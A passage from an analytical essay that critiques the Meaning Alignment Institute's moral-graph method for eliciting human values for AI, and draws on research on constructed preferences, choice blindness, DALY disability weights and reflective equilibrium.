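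Take three values, A, B and C, and two votes. One voter judges B wiser than A, and another judges C wiser than B. Every value receives an equal share of the random jumps, including the jumps from C, which has no link leading onward. A receives nothing else. B also receives 0.85 of A's score, and C receives 0.85 of B's:

- A = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × C/3
- B = A + 0.85 × A = 1.85 × A
- C = A + 0.85 × B = 2.57 × A

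The scores must add up to 1, so A gets about 0.18, B about 0.34 and C about 0.47. C wins, although B and C have one direct vote each and nobody compared C with A.

Klingefjord and colleagues want votes to build on each other in this way. They compare it to filling an unusual job. A direct vote would pick the best-known candidate, but a recruiter who asks everyone to name the best person they know, and then follows the chain of referrals, may find someone few people have heard of. In the trial, they looked at women who had told the chatbot that they had considered an abortion or had one. The value these women expressed most often, Informed Autonomy, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly.

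This result is promising, but the sample is small. The researchers found 60 such conversations, and only 22 percent of them, about 13, produced Informed Autonomy. The other women expressed 19 different values, and there is as much reason to treat those values as what experience teaches.

Mistakes travel along the same links. Suppose that C beat B only because GPT-4 told that story especially well. The scores with and without the slanted link, and with the link reversed, are:

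| Links | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wiser than A, C wiser than B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| B wiser than A only | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| B wiser than A, B wiser than C | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

One link moves C from joint last place to first, and C also gains the support that a different voter gave to B. In the real graph a link needs a majority, so a single voter cannot do this, but a slanted story can if it persuades most of its readers.

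The ranking also assumes that if B improves on A, and C improves on B, then C improves on A. This assumption may fail when the improvements are of different kinds. B might clarify A, while C balances B against a concern that people who hold A have good reason to ignore. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and report some support for it over a single step.

### What the trial found

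The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 links. In the survey, 70.3 percent agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 percent agreed that they had gained respect for the other participants. For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. Participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question.

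People can enjoy an interview and feel understood whether or not their values have improved, so these ratings are little more than evidence that participants accept the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once a model that uses the graph does things some participants dislike.

A more relevant figure is the 89 percent who accepted their own value's place in the graph, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, Klingefjord and colleagues say they showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they say that 89 percent of people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own. The appendix version would be the trial's best evidence of gains in wisdom, since those people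 would have ranked someone else's value above their own. The main text supports a weaker reading, because a person can think her value lost fairly and still prefer it.

The graph was also coherent, with only one small cycle. In a cycle, participants judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, so none of the three ranks highest. Contradictory votes would tend to produce cycles, but cycles had little chance to form here because the graph's 100 links cover less than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values. GPT-4 also chose which stories to write. If it consistently wrote them in the direction it favoured, and readers usually approved, the graph would have had almost no cycles whatever the participants believed.

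Each link is also based on few votes. With three stories each, 500 people could cast at most 1,500 votes. That would average 15 per link even if every vote had gone to a pair in the final graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the scenario that produced them. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to use in theirs. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise.

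It could also mean that participants could not tell which values suited which scenario. They did reject most of the cards. But a value that fits questions about rioters' weapons and homework equally well may be too general to guide an answer to either, and the researchers say elsewhere that their cards are an advance because they are specific to a context. The selection of cards also made a tie more likely. From popular and recent cards, the software chose those closest in theme to each participant's own, which filtered out many that would have looked out of place. Including a few cards that plainly did not fit would have shown whether participants could tell the difference.

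### Whether the reversed story would have worked as well

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to imply a gain in wisdom because people who simply compare two cards may vote for the one they like. A story shows them the particular sense in which one value might be wiser, and the researchers say this makes voters more likely, though not certain, to use "wiser" as the definition intends. They liken the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear each other's reasons before they judge. But a participant who reads about discipline and curiosity gets only the case for curiosity, whereas in a good deliberative forum somebody can speak for the other side.

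A story in favour of discipline is easy to write. The narrator used to chase whatever seemed exciting, taking up a new passion every few months and finishing nothing. Then a friend persuaded her to practise the cello for half an hour each morning, whether she felt like it or not. By spring she could play the pieces that had first made her curious about the instrument, and she realised that discipline had helped her achieve what she had hoped to achieve by following her curiosity. This story also includes a good that the two values share and an account of what the narrator learned.

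By Taylor's standard, the move from discipline to curiosity is a gain only if the story of the reverse move is less plausible. A researcher could test this by having the same model write both stories with the same instructions and showing each participant one of them at random. If 80 percent approve of the move to curiosity and 20 percent approve of the move to discipline, the votes reflect something about the values. If 80 percent approve of the first and 75 percent approve of the second, the votes mostly reflect how well the model tells stories, and the link should be removed from the graph.

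Neither account of the trial reports such a comparison. The Meaning Alignment Institute says voters could also call a change a decrease in wisdom, and that it dropped a link when a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. Of 71 candidate links with enough votes, it dropped two for this reason. That is some evidence that voters agreed about direction, but a voter who has seen only one story has to think of the opposing one herself, and few people will do that in a 15-minute survey.

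Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the method is open to bias from the model, and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a future superintelligent AI could extend the graph while people check its reasoning, but says this would work only if the AI cannot produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. A reversed-story test would check that condition, which also applies to GPT-4 in the 2023 trial. The condition has become harder to meet since then, because newer models write more persuasively, and experiments have found that chatbots can shift people's moral judgments.

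Participants also judged a change in an imaginary person. None of them had to face a conflict between their own answers, as Dana does, or revise anything in order to vote. This may have made their judgments clearer in one respect, since people notice inconsistencies more readily in others than in themselves. But "wiser than" is defined by what a person no longer needs once she has learned to live by the new value, and reading a paragraph about astronomy does not show a participant whether she could do without discipline.

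Klingefjord and colleagues answer that people can assess moral reasoning they have not lived through, and much ordinary moral advice depends on this. They also suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. That would be a clear improvement, because a researcher could ask a real person a year later whether she still stands by the change. The sample would have to include people who moved in the opposite direction and people who regretted the move.

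### What the institute did next

When the 2024 paper came out, its authors were fine-tuning a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer to use that model. They had warned in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, that a graph might need to be bigger than they expected before it improved on existing methods. Two undated pages from the Meaning Alignment Institute describe related work. *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", still in progress, for training an open-source model. "Synthetic" suggests that a language model would supply values or links that participants supplied in the trial. *Wise AI* describes a tool that compares two responses to a moral situation and automatically rates which is wiser. If models cast the votes as well as write the stories, the graph will lose its main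 claim to legitimacy, which is that a representative group of people endorsed the links.

By June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute had also proposed market intermediaries to promote human flourishing once AI is as capable as people. Later that year, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the moral graph's notion of a value part of a broader programme for aligning AI systems and institutions with what people care about. They argue that a record of preferences cannot distinguish moral progress, such as a society coming to reject slavery, from arbitrary change, because it shows only that preferences shifted.

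Edelman and colleagues call for "thick" models of value, which would also represent people's reasons, though they describe these models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Such models should help distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by outside pressure or manipulation. The moral graph's votes would have to track this distinction.

Others share their criticism of preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning a machine with people's preferences is enough to align it with their values. Those doubts are a good reason to ask people what they value and why, but they don't bear on whether a majority vote on a one-sided story can identify the wiser of two values.

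## The view that the procedure produces the revisions it records

On the correction view, Dana's revision comes from an opinion she already held, and on the wisdom view it comes from a better value that she came to recognise. On a third view, the interview produced it. Dana may have had no opinion about AI assistants and resignation letters until a researcher asked for one. If so, she put together an answer on the spot, then put together another when the researcher told her that the first conflicted with her principle. Her revision is then an elicitation artifact, which means that it reflects how the researcher asked the question rather than what she values.

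On this view, Dana may have cared for years about people's freedom and welfare, but these values do not settle what the assistant should do about the letter, so the details of the procedure determine her answer. A different procedure would have led her to a different answer, and she might have felt just as sure of it.

### Answers that depend on how the question is asked

The idea of constructed preferences grew out of research on gambling. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the riskier bet a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

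In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic explains that people setting a price for a bet seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen other explanations, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But such penalties give people a reason to make their answers match, whatever they first answered, so the final answers need not be what people had wanted all along.

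The same thing happens when lives are at stake. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67 percent preferred that one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

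Nobody can say which of these figures is the public's real view, because there is no independent measurement to check them against. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. The resignation letter is unfamiliar, and Dana also answered two kinds of question, first rating a principle and then choosing between two behaviours. The change of format could have produced her conflict, as it produced the gamblers', before anyone confronted her with it.

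### Three ways a confrontation could produce a revision

Psychologists have described at least three mechanisms that could produce Dana's revision even if she has discovered nothing about her values. They predict different things:

- Cognitive dissonance. This is the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. If Dana revises to relieve it, the change should come after the researcher points out the conflict, and she should give up whichever answer costs her least. Reassuring her that most people have such conflicts should make her less likely to revise, although it tells her nothing about the letter.
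- Coherence shifts. While Dana is making up her mind, she unknowingly adjusts her other beliefs to support the verdict she is starting to favour. The adjustments should begin before she states a verdict, extend to beliefs about plain facts, and fade once the decision no longer matters to her.
- Defending whatever looks like one's own answer. Dana explains and justifies the answer that the researcher attributes to her. If the researcher attributes the wrong one, she should often justify that instead.

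People could also revise their principles or judgments to please the researcher, but all three of these mechanisms could affect someone who does not care what the researcher thinks.

### Adjusting beliefs to fit a verdict

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students how desirable they found various features of a job, such as a short commute or a cubicle. The students then chose between two offers, one with a better salary and more holiday, the other with a private office and a shorter commute. When they rated the features again straight after choosing, their ratings had moved in favour of the offer they had picked, although nobody had given them any argument about the features.

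A week later, the ratings had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of offers, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. Simon and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments in which most of the shift came before the decision. That timing does not fit dissonance, at least if dissonance is discomfort about a choice already made.

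These studies were small and involved imaginary jobs. Before the final ratings, the researchers told the students that the offers had fallen through, so the students no longer had a decision to support. The shifts only strengthened preferences the students already had. Simon and colleagues found no sign of reversals, whereas Dana reverses her verdict. A coherence shift could still help explain her reversal if she was close to undecided at first.

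Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, looked for the same pattern in a moral dilemma. They asked 251 people in the UK to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it. Before and after the decision, participants rated their agreement with 14 claims from the two arguments. Some claims were about values, such as whether the environment or human welfare should come first, and others were factual, such as whether the mine would create many jobs.

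In the group, 118 people approved the mine and 132 refused it. The two sides had started with fairly similar beliefs, but each moved towards the claims that supported its own verdict, and they ended much further apart.

A second study, with 600 Australian students, tested when this happens. Some students gave their verdict only after rating the claims a second time, and their beliefs had still moved towards it, so they were not defending a decision they had announced. Of two other groups, one read about the country's coal, its environment and its people's needs without having to trade these off, and the other read a history of pasta. Neither group's beliefs moved towards its later verdict, so the shifts did not come only from rating the same claims twice.

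A less troubling explanation is that some participants may have found one adviser more convincing, changed their beliefs, and then decided based on those beliefs. People are supposed to use arguments this way, and doing so would produce much the same pattern. The job experiment is harder to explain this way, because it contained no arguments.

If coherence shifts do occur during a confrontation, they could change Dana's coverage claim as well as her principle and her verdict. She might come to feel that a few questions about savings are not really second-guessing, because that belief lets her keep both the principle and the verdict. Her confidence would not be evidence that she was right. In both of Runagall-McNaull and colleagues' studies, people were more confident when their final beliefs fit their verdict, and those beliefs had shifted to fit it.

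Asking Dana again after a week would help show whether the new answer is a coherence shift like those in the job experiment. If it is, it should have weakened by then, and probably sooner. Runagall-McNaull and colleagues mention evidence that revised moral beliefs can influence other judgments for several hours, so an interviewer who asks a follow-up question after ten minutes learns little about whether the change will last.

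### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to find out whether people notice when someone reverses their moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave each a two-page survey on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these participants, 81 rated general moral principles, and the other 79 rated statements about concrete issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

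Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing versions of the statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

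The experimenter then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. After each statement, the experimenter checked the participant's position by asking, in effect, "so you do agree that...?" The analysis left out trials in which the trick failed, as well as neutral ratings, because reversing them doesn't change their meaning.

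Participants noticed 34 percent of the reversed principles and 49 percent of the reversed issues on the spot, and usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Some said after the experiment that they had felt something was wrong, and counting these reports brings the totals to about 44 and 50 percent. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

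Three raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, unanimously judged 53 percent of participants to have argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People whose original ratings were more extreme tended to argue more strongly for the reverse, so these were not half-hearted efforts to be polite.

Hall and colleagues had made it easy for participants to object. They told them that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and participants could simply have said they had ticked the wrong box. Even so, some may have trusted the sheet over their own memory, which is usually sensible. That would explain why they accepted the answer, but not how they came up with reasons for it so easily.

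Participants in the experiment caught about half of the reversals, and were more likely to catch them when they had rated a statement strongly. Politically active participants were better at noticing reversed issues than reversed principles, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before. But 31 percent of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, and people who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

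Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have replicated this effect, known as choice blindness, in various domains. People can come to like a swapped option more in the seconds after the choice. It is unknown whether the moral reversals would have lasted, because Hall and colleagues explained the trick to everyone at the end.

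The correction view predicts that Dana will be able to say what was wrong with her old answer. These results make that prediction a weaker test. People can give fluent reasons for an opinion they rejected a few minutes earlier, so a good explanation from Dana is poor evidence that the revision is really hers.

They are also relevant to the moral graph's values cards. Some participants might have approved a card that misreported their values, though not everyone would have, since the Christian woman objected twice to hers. Researchers could measure this by reversing one item on a random sample of cards and counting how many people object. They would then tell everyone about the reversal.

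### The exercise behind the disability weights

In the 1990s an exercise of this kind helped to determine how the world measures disease. The Global Burden of Disease project measures the harm of illness in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that one DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to poor health. To add the two, researchers need a disability weight for each condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

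For the 1996 weights, a panel of health professionals considered 22 conditions, including blindness, by a method called the person trade-off. They took the position of a decision-maker buying health programmes and answered two questions about each condition. For blindness, the questions amount to these:

1. How many blind people would have to live one more year for this to be as good as 1,000 healthy people living one more year?
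2. How many blind people would have to get their sight back for a year for this to be as good as 1,000 healthy people living one more year?

Call the two answers *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the weight for blindness *w*. If a year of healthy life counts as 1, a year of life with blindness counts as 1 − *w*, and restoring someone's sight for a year adds *w*. So each answer implies a weight:

- *n*₁ × (1 − *w*) = 1,000
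- *n*₂ × *w* = 1,000

The two answers imply the same weight only if 1,000/*n*₁ + 1,000/*n*₂ = 1. These pairs satisfy the rule:

| Answer to question 1 | Weight for blindness | Answer to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1,250 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 0.6 | 1,667 |

Suppose a panel member answers 1,000 to the first question because she thinks a blind person's life is worth saving as much as anyone else's. She answers 5,000 to the second because she thinks restoring sight is valuable too. Her answers imply weights of 0 and 0.2, so under the rule she has contradicted herself.

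*Preferences and person trade‐offs* (Mansley and Elbasha, 2003) reports that the organisers told participants the two questions were meant to reveal logical inconsistencies in their answers, and required them to change any answers that broke the rule. Participants received a table of matching answers and had to settle on a single weight. The group then discussed the highest and lowest values, after which participants could revise their own in private.

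They could therefore change either answer, and nobody had to adopt the group's view, but they could not keep both answers or reject the rule. The rule also determined which answer an egalitarian had to give up. If she kept her first answer, she had to say that no number of cures could be as good as saving 1,000 lives. If she thought some number could be, she had to raise her first answer above 1,000, which meant valuing a year of a blind person's life less than a year of a healthy person's.

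In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected that the exercise forced participants into discriminatory positions and that the resulting weights were basically artefacts. Their correction, also titled *The value of DALY life* (2000), restores the missing words "for fairness" to the statement that researchers originally developed the person trade-off to include such concerns. A participant who gave what she considered a fair answer to the first question would have had to abandon it.

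The rule is a coverage claim in mathematical form. It assumes that the value of saving someone's life and the value of curing them can both be measured on a single scale of health. The panel member can deny this, since she may think that everyone has an equal claim to have their life saved, whatever their health, and that blind people also benefit greatly from regaining their sight. Mansley and Elbasha prove that logically consistent, rational people can break the rule, which holds only for people whose social values have a particular form.

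In a response to the BMJ paper *The value of DALY life*, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four colleagues argued that Arnesen and Nord had misread disability weights. They said the weights describe how severe a condition is, not how much a disabled person's life is worth. Without such weights, they argued, preventing or curing a disability would count for nothing, which would be the real discrimination. They are right that a measure of disease needs some way to count disability. But they agreed that the two questions need not produce the same values, because they are "simply different questions", and this concedes the objection to forcing the answers to match.

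Arnesen and Nord replied by quoting an earlier defence by Christopher Murray, who led the work on DALYs, and Arnab Acharya, which said that people in different groups consistently prefer, after suitable deliberation, to extend healthy people's lives. If the deliberation included the table of matching answers, this agreement proves little, since everyone who put any value on a cure had to reach that preference. The same problem affects attempts to check the weights by repeating the exercise. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* reports that 35 American volunteers answered the same two questions under the same protocol. Any agreement with the original panel could come from shared values or from the rule that both groups had to follow.

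According to Arnesen and Nord, Murray and his colleagues had recognised by 1999 that the paired questions were a mistake and had proposed a new approach. For the 2010 round, researchers surveyed almost 14,000 people in their homes and more than 16,000 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different conditions and said which one was healthier. Online respondents also compared life-saving programmes with disease-prevention programmes, so that researchers could place the results on the scale from 0 to 1. Respondents did not have to reconcile two answers. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, part of the 2021 round, still uses weights from surveys of this kind.

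The weight for blindness fell from 0.6 to 0.195 in the 2010 round, and *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* reports that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially with it. The consistency rule cannot fully explain the old figure, because between the two rounds researchers also changed the questions, the descriptions of the conditions and the people they asked, and moved from measuring lost wellbeing to lost health. People still constructed answers under the new method. When researchers rewrote the description of deafness to say more about social isolation, its weight rose from 0.09 to 0.32.

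### Better and worse ways to construct an answer

Even if Dana had no opinion about the letter before the interview, some of the answers she could construct may be better than others. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps to build the values. Since values can be built well or badly, they propose a "building code" for the procedures. Slovic takes a similar position, and accepts that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through.

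This reply supports the wisdom view more than the correction view. If Dana had no earlier opinion, her revision did not recover one, but she may still have reached a better answer than she started with. *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations* draws a similar contrast. A changed answer is a sign of unreliable measurement if people already have settled preferences, but a product of deliberation if they construct their preferences.

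Dana's answer would have to meet several conditions to be well constructed. She should have considered the reasons for writing the letter at once and for raising savings first. She should have been free to deny that her principle covers the case or to leave the conflict alone, options the panel members did not have. Her answer should stay the same despite changes she thinks are irrelevant, such as a different order of questions. If choosing and rating lead her to different answers, the researcher should show her both and let her say whether the difference matters. She should also give the same answer a week later, without being reminded of it, when any coherence shift has probably faded.

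The 1996 panel met some of these conditions. Its members answered in two ways, thought about the differences, heard from people who disagreed, and reconsidered in private. But a rule that treated one contestable view of fairness as a matter of logic spoiled the exercise.

An answer could meet every condition and still be one of several that Dana might have constructed equally well. People running a consultation to find a single rule for an AI assistant would then need some other reason to choose among those answers, and could not claim that her values had already determined the choice. How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Payne and colleagues say that a building code should differ depending on whether the aim is to design something or to predict behaviour. A company that wants to know how users will react to an assistant tomorrow may learn more from Dana's first answer,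 however she arrived at it, than from one that took her a week to construct.

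## The view that an inconsistency may be better left alone

Suppose the researcher asked Dana neutral questions, offered her all six ways to resolve the conflict and came back a week later. Dana dropped her principle against second-guessing and has stood by the change since. On a fourth view, she may be no better off than before, even though her answers are now consistent and nobody steered her.

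There are four reasons for thinking so, and someone can accept any of them and reject the others. Views that fit together can all be wrong. Dana's answers may never have conflicted. A verdict she has adjusted to fit a principle is weaker evidence about the case than one she gave without thinking of the principle. And if she is unsure, it may be more reasonable to keep two conflicting commitments than to pick one.

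### Views that fit together and are wrong

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs more coherent does not justify them unless some were credible to begin with. Scientists can start from observations, but Brandt thought that being convinced of a moral claim does not by itself make the claim more credible than fiction. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked, in a passage that Knight quotes.

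Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, raised a similar problem for Goodman's account of logic, using examples where we know the right answer. Gamblers often believe that a number is due because it has not come up for a long time. Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think these gamblers would reject the general rule. Henry Coppée endorsed it in an 1874 logic textbook, writing that if one face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, the chances of its coming up get "stronger and stronger". His rule and his particular inferences match, so on Goodman's account both are justified, although with fair dice both are mistaken. Stich and Nisbett concede that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and that psychologists had shown people following such rules more often than endorsing them.

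Confronting Coppée would not have helped, because he had no conflict to point out. A gambler does have one if he accepts that past rolls of the dice don't affect the next but keeps betting on numbers he thinks are due. He can become consistent by changing his bets or by deciding that past rolls do affect the next, but if he does the second, he loses his only true belief on the subject.

A defender of Goodman could reply that more reflection would expose the fallacy, and it often does. When Stich and Nisbett asked people how past throws could affect future ones without any causal connection between them, people were quite willing to give up the gambler's rule. But Stich and Nisbett also got a few people to doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. This is wrong because later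 tosses dilute the run without cancelling it. They stopped before converting anyone, for what they call obvious moral reasons, so they don't know how many people the bad argument would have persuaded. Someone reflecting alone could also think of the bad argument without ever thinking of the good one.

In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone calm and well informed, with nothing to gain, who is confident that we are morally required to kill at random now and then. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium without error and still believes this at the end. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the method can lead people to unreasonable beliefs.

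Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that it depends on what else the man believes. If the rest of his moral views are ordinary, this one will clash with nearly all of them, and he should soon drop it. It could survive if many of his other views are just as perverse, or if he is far surer of it than of anything else. In that case he is badly wrong, but Cath doubts that he is obviously unreasonable. This seems a good defence of the man's rationality, but it offers less reassurance to anyone who plans to base rules on his answers.

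The best reply to all three examples is that they leave out the wide version of reflective equilibrium, which brings in rival principles and background theories. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop this version, added an independence constraint, under which a background theory should rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle. Dana might defend her principle with the theory that adults are the best judges of their own interests. The theory gives her principle new support if she believes it because of how people's decisions tend to turn out, but not if she believes it only because second-guessing people strikes her as wrong, since her principle already rests on that conviction.

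Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, concede part of Brandt's point. They think coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility, but probably can't create credibility from nothing. Kelly and McGrath would go further and let people start only from judgments they are justified in holding. Knight doubts that this is wise. The usual objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that reflection is supposed to help work out what counts as justified. In a public consultation, the researcher would presumably have to decide which judgments qualify, which would be awkward.

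Wide reflective equilibrium may well answer Brandt's objection, but that reply doesn't apply to Dana's survey, because the survey showed her only that two of her answers conflicted.

### Differences that the designer missed

Stich and Nisbett mention in a footnote that the gambler's reasoning is sometimes sound. The longer you have waited for a lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds, provided that it is working. Suppose a researcher tells a participant that she is inconsistent because she thinks a lift can be due but a roll of the dice can't. The participant is right about both, because a working lift gets closer to arriving as you wait, whereas earlier rolls don't affect the next one. But she may not be able to explain this on the spot.

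Moral cases leave more room for this kind of mistake, since participants may not be judging the case that the designer wrote. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, discusses two ways this can happen:

- People may not accept what the scenario stipulates. In the footbridge case, they may suspect that the man's body wouldn't stop the trolley. Baderin has only anecdotal evidence that this is common, but one group of researchers took it seriously enough to ask participants to suspend disbelief and to exclude those who could not.
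- People may answer a neighbouring question. Someone asked whether a person is morally responsible for an act may answer whether that person should be punished for it.

In the scenario, the user has made up their mind, but Dana may not believe this of someone who has just had a bad day. Or she may have judged what a good friend would do, when her principle was about what a company's product should do. Either way, her answers conflict only on the researcher's reading of the case.

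She may also see a relevant difference before she can describe it. Chang's two secretaries could compare their bosses before anyone had named sexual harassment. A researcher who asked them for the principle behind their comparison, and took their silence as a sign of confusion, would have been wrong.

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, make the more radical claim that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of Dancy's examples, you borrow a book from someone and then discover that they stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. If reasons work like this, a principle is at most a rough summary of past cases, and a conflict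 with a new verdict is no reason to revise the verdict. Dana would not need to add an exception either, because no list of exceptions would ever be complete.

One worry is that this view protects bad verdicts as well as good ones. An employer who keeps rejecting applicants from one ethnic group could also say that he sees a difference he can't put into words. Particularism does not excuse him, since particularists still think that two cases must differ if they are to get different verdicts. People can also give up principles without giving up consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of reflective equilibrium in which people make their judgments consistent with each other without having to state any principles.

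Testing more cases would help distinguish the employer from the secretaries. If Dana is responding to a real difference, she should be able to sort new cases by it, and sort them the same way a week later, even if she can't name it. A researcher could vary the user's savings, mood and job prospects one at a time and see which changes her verdict. The employer's verdicts would presumably change with the applicant's ethnicity and little else. This would take longer than a single confrontation, but it could help Dana put the difference into words.

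### Verdicts as evidence about cases

Baderin gives a reason to collect people's verdicts on cases without asking them to reconcile those verdicts with their principles. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium test principles against judgments of cases, but judgments derived from the principles can't test them. Philosophers have trouble keeping the two separate because they know which principle each case is meant to challenge, and some have built careers on one of the principles. Most members of the public have no such career at stake, so Baderin proposes that philosophers take verdicts from the public and do the reconciling themselves. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, she likens the public to the coders scientists often use to classify observations, who don't know what the experiment is meant to show.

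On this approach, a conflict between the public's principles and its judgments of cases can be a good sign. Baderin cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, who found that people reject the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents. But when given a concrete case in which one person does better purely through natural talent, they tend to say that this person deserves more. Baderin thinks the mismatch suggests that they are responding to the case itself rather than applying a principle to it.

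If she is right, confronting people may make their verdicts less useful as evidence, though she does not draw this conclusion herself. Suppose 70 of 100 participants first say that the assistant should bring up savings before it writes the letter. The researcher then reminds them of their principle, and most switch. An analyst who reports that the public's verdicts support the principle would be using the principle as evidence for itself. Dana's first verdict was not entirely independent of the principle either, since she had endorsed it a few minutes earlier.

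Baderin uses an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman to answer the natural objection that untutored verdicts are careless. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and wait before answering. The order and wording of the cases influenced these participants as much as the others, and philosophers were no less influenced than other educated people. The experiment is a fair reply to someone who thinks reflection makes verdicts reliable. It does not show that confronting people with conflicts is useless, because no participant was shown a conflict between their own answers.

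Baderin also limits her own argument. She accepts that people may later revise a verdict because a principle has convinced them, and asks for independence only in first judgments and in judgments of new cases. She is looking for moral truth rather than rules that the public has agreed to. A group that wants public consent to its rules has good reason to ask what people think once they have seen the conflict. It can collect both independent and revised verdicts if it asks for verdicts before mentioning any principle, or asks different people, and keeps the first verdicts alongside the revised ones.

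### Being fairly sure of both

So far Dana has accepted or rejected each claim, but people are often less sure than that. Suppose she is 60 percent sure of her principle and 60 percent sure of her verdict. If the researcher makes her keep one and give up the other, the record will omit a claim she thinks is more likely true than false.

The numbers may look contradictory, since they add up to 120 percent. They would be if she were certain of the coverage claim, because then the principle and the verdict could not both be true. But she can doubt that too. At least one of the three statements must be false, so her doubts about them have to add up to at least 100 percent. She has 40 percent doubt about the principle and 40 percent about the verdict, which leaves at least 20 percent for the coverage claim. If she is exactly 80 percent sure that the principle covers the resignation letter, her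 view looks like this:

| Which statement is false | Dana's probability |
|---|---|
| The principle | 40% |
| The verdict | 40% |
| The coverage claim | 20% |

Dana can coherently know that exactly one of the three is false without knowing which. If she now treats the principle as false, she must, given her own numbers, be certain of the verdict, although the researcher has told her nothing new about resignations. If 100 people with the same numbers all happened to drop the principle, the report would show unanimous rejection of a principle that each of them thinks is probably right.

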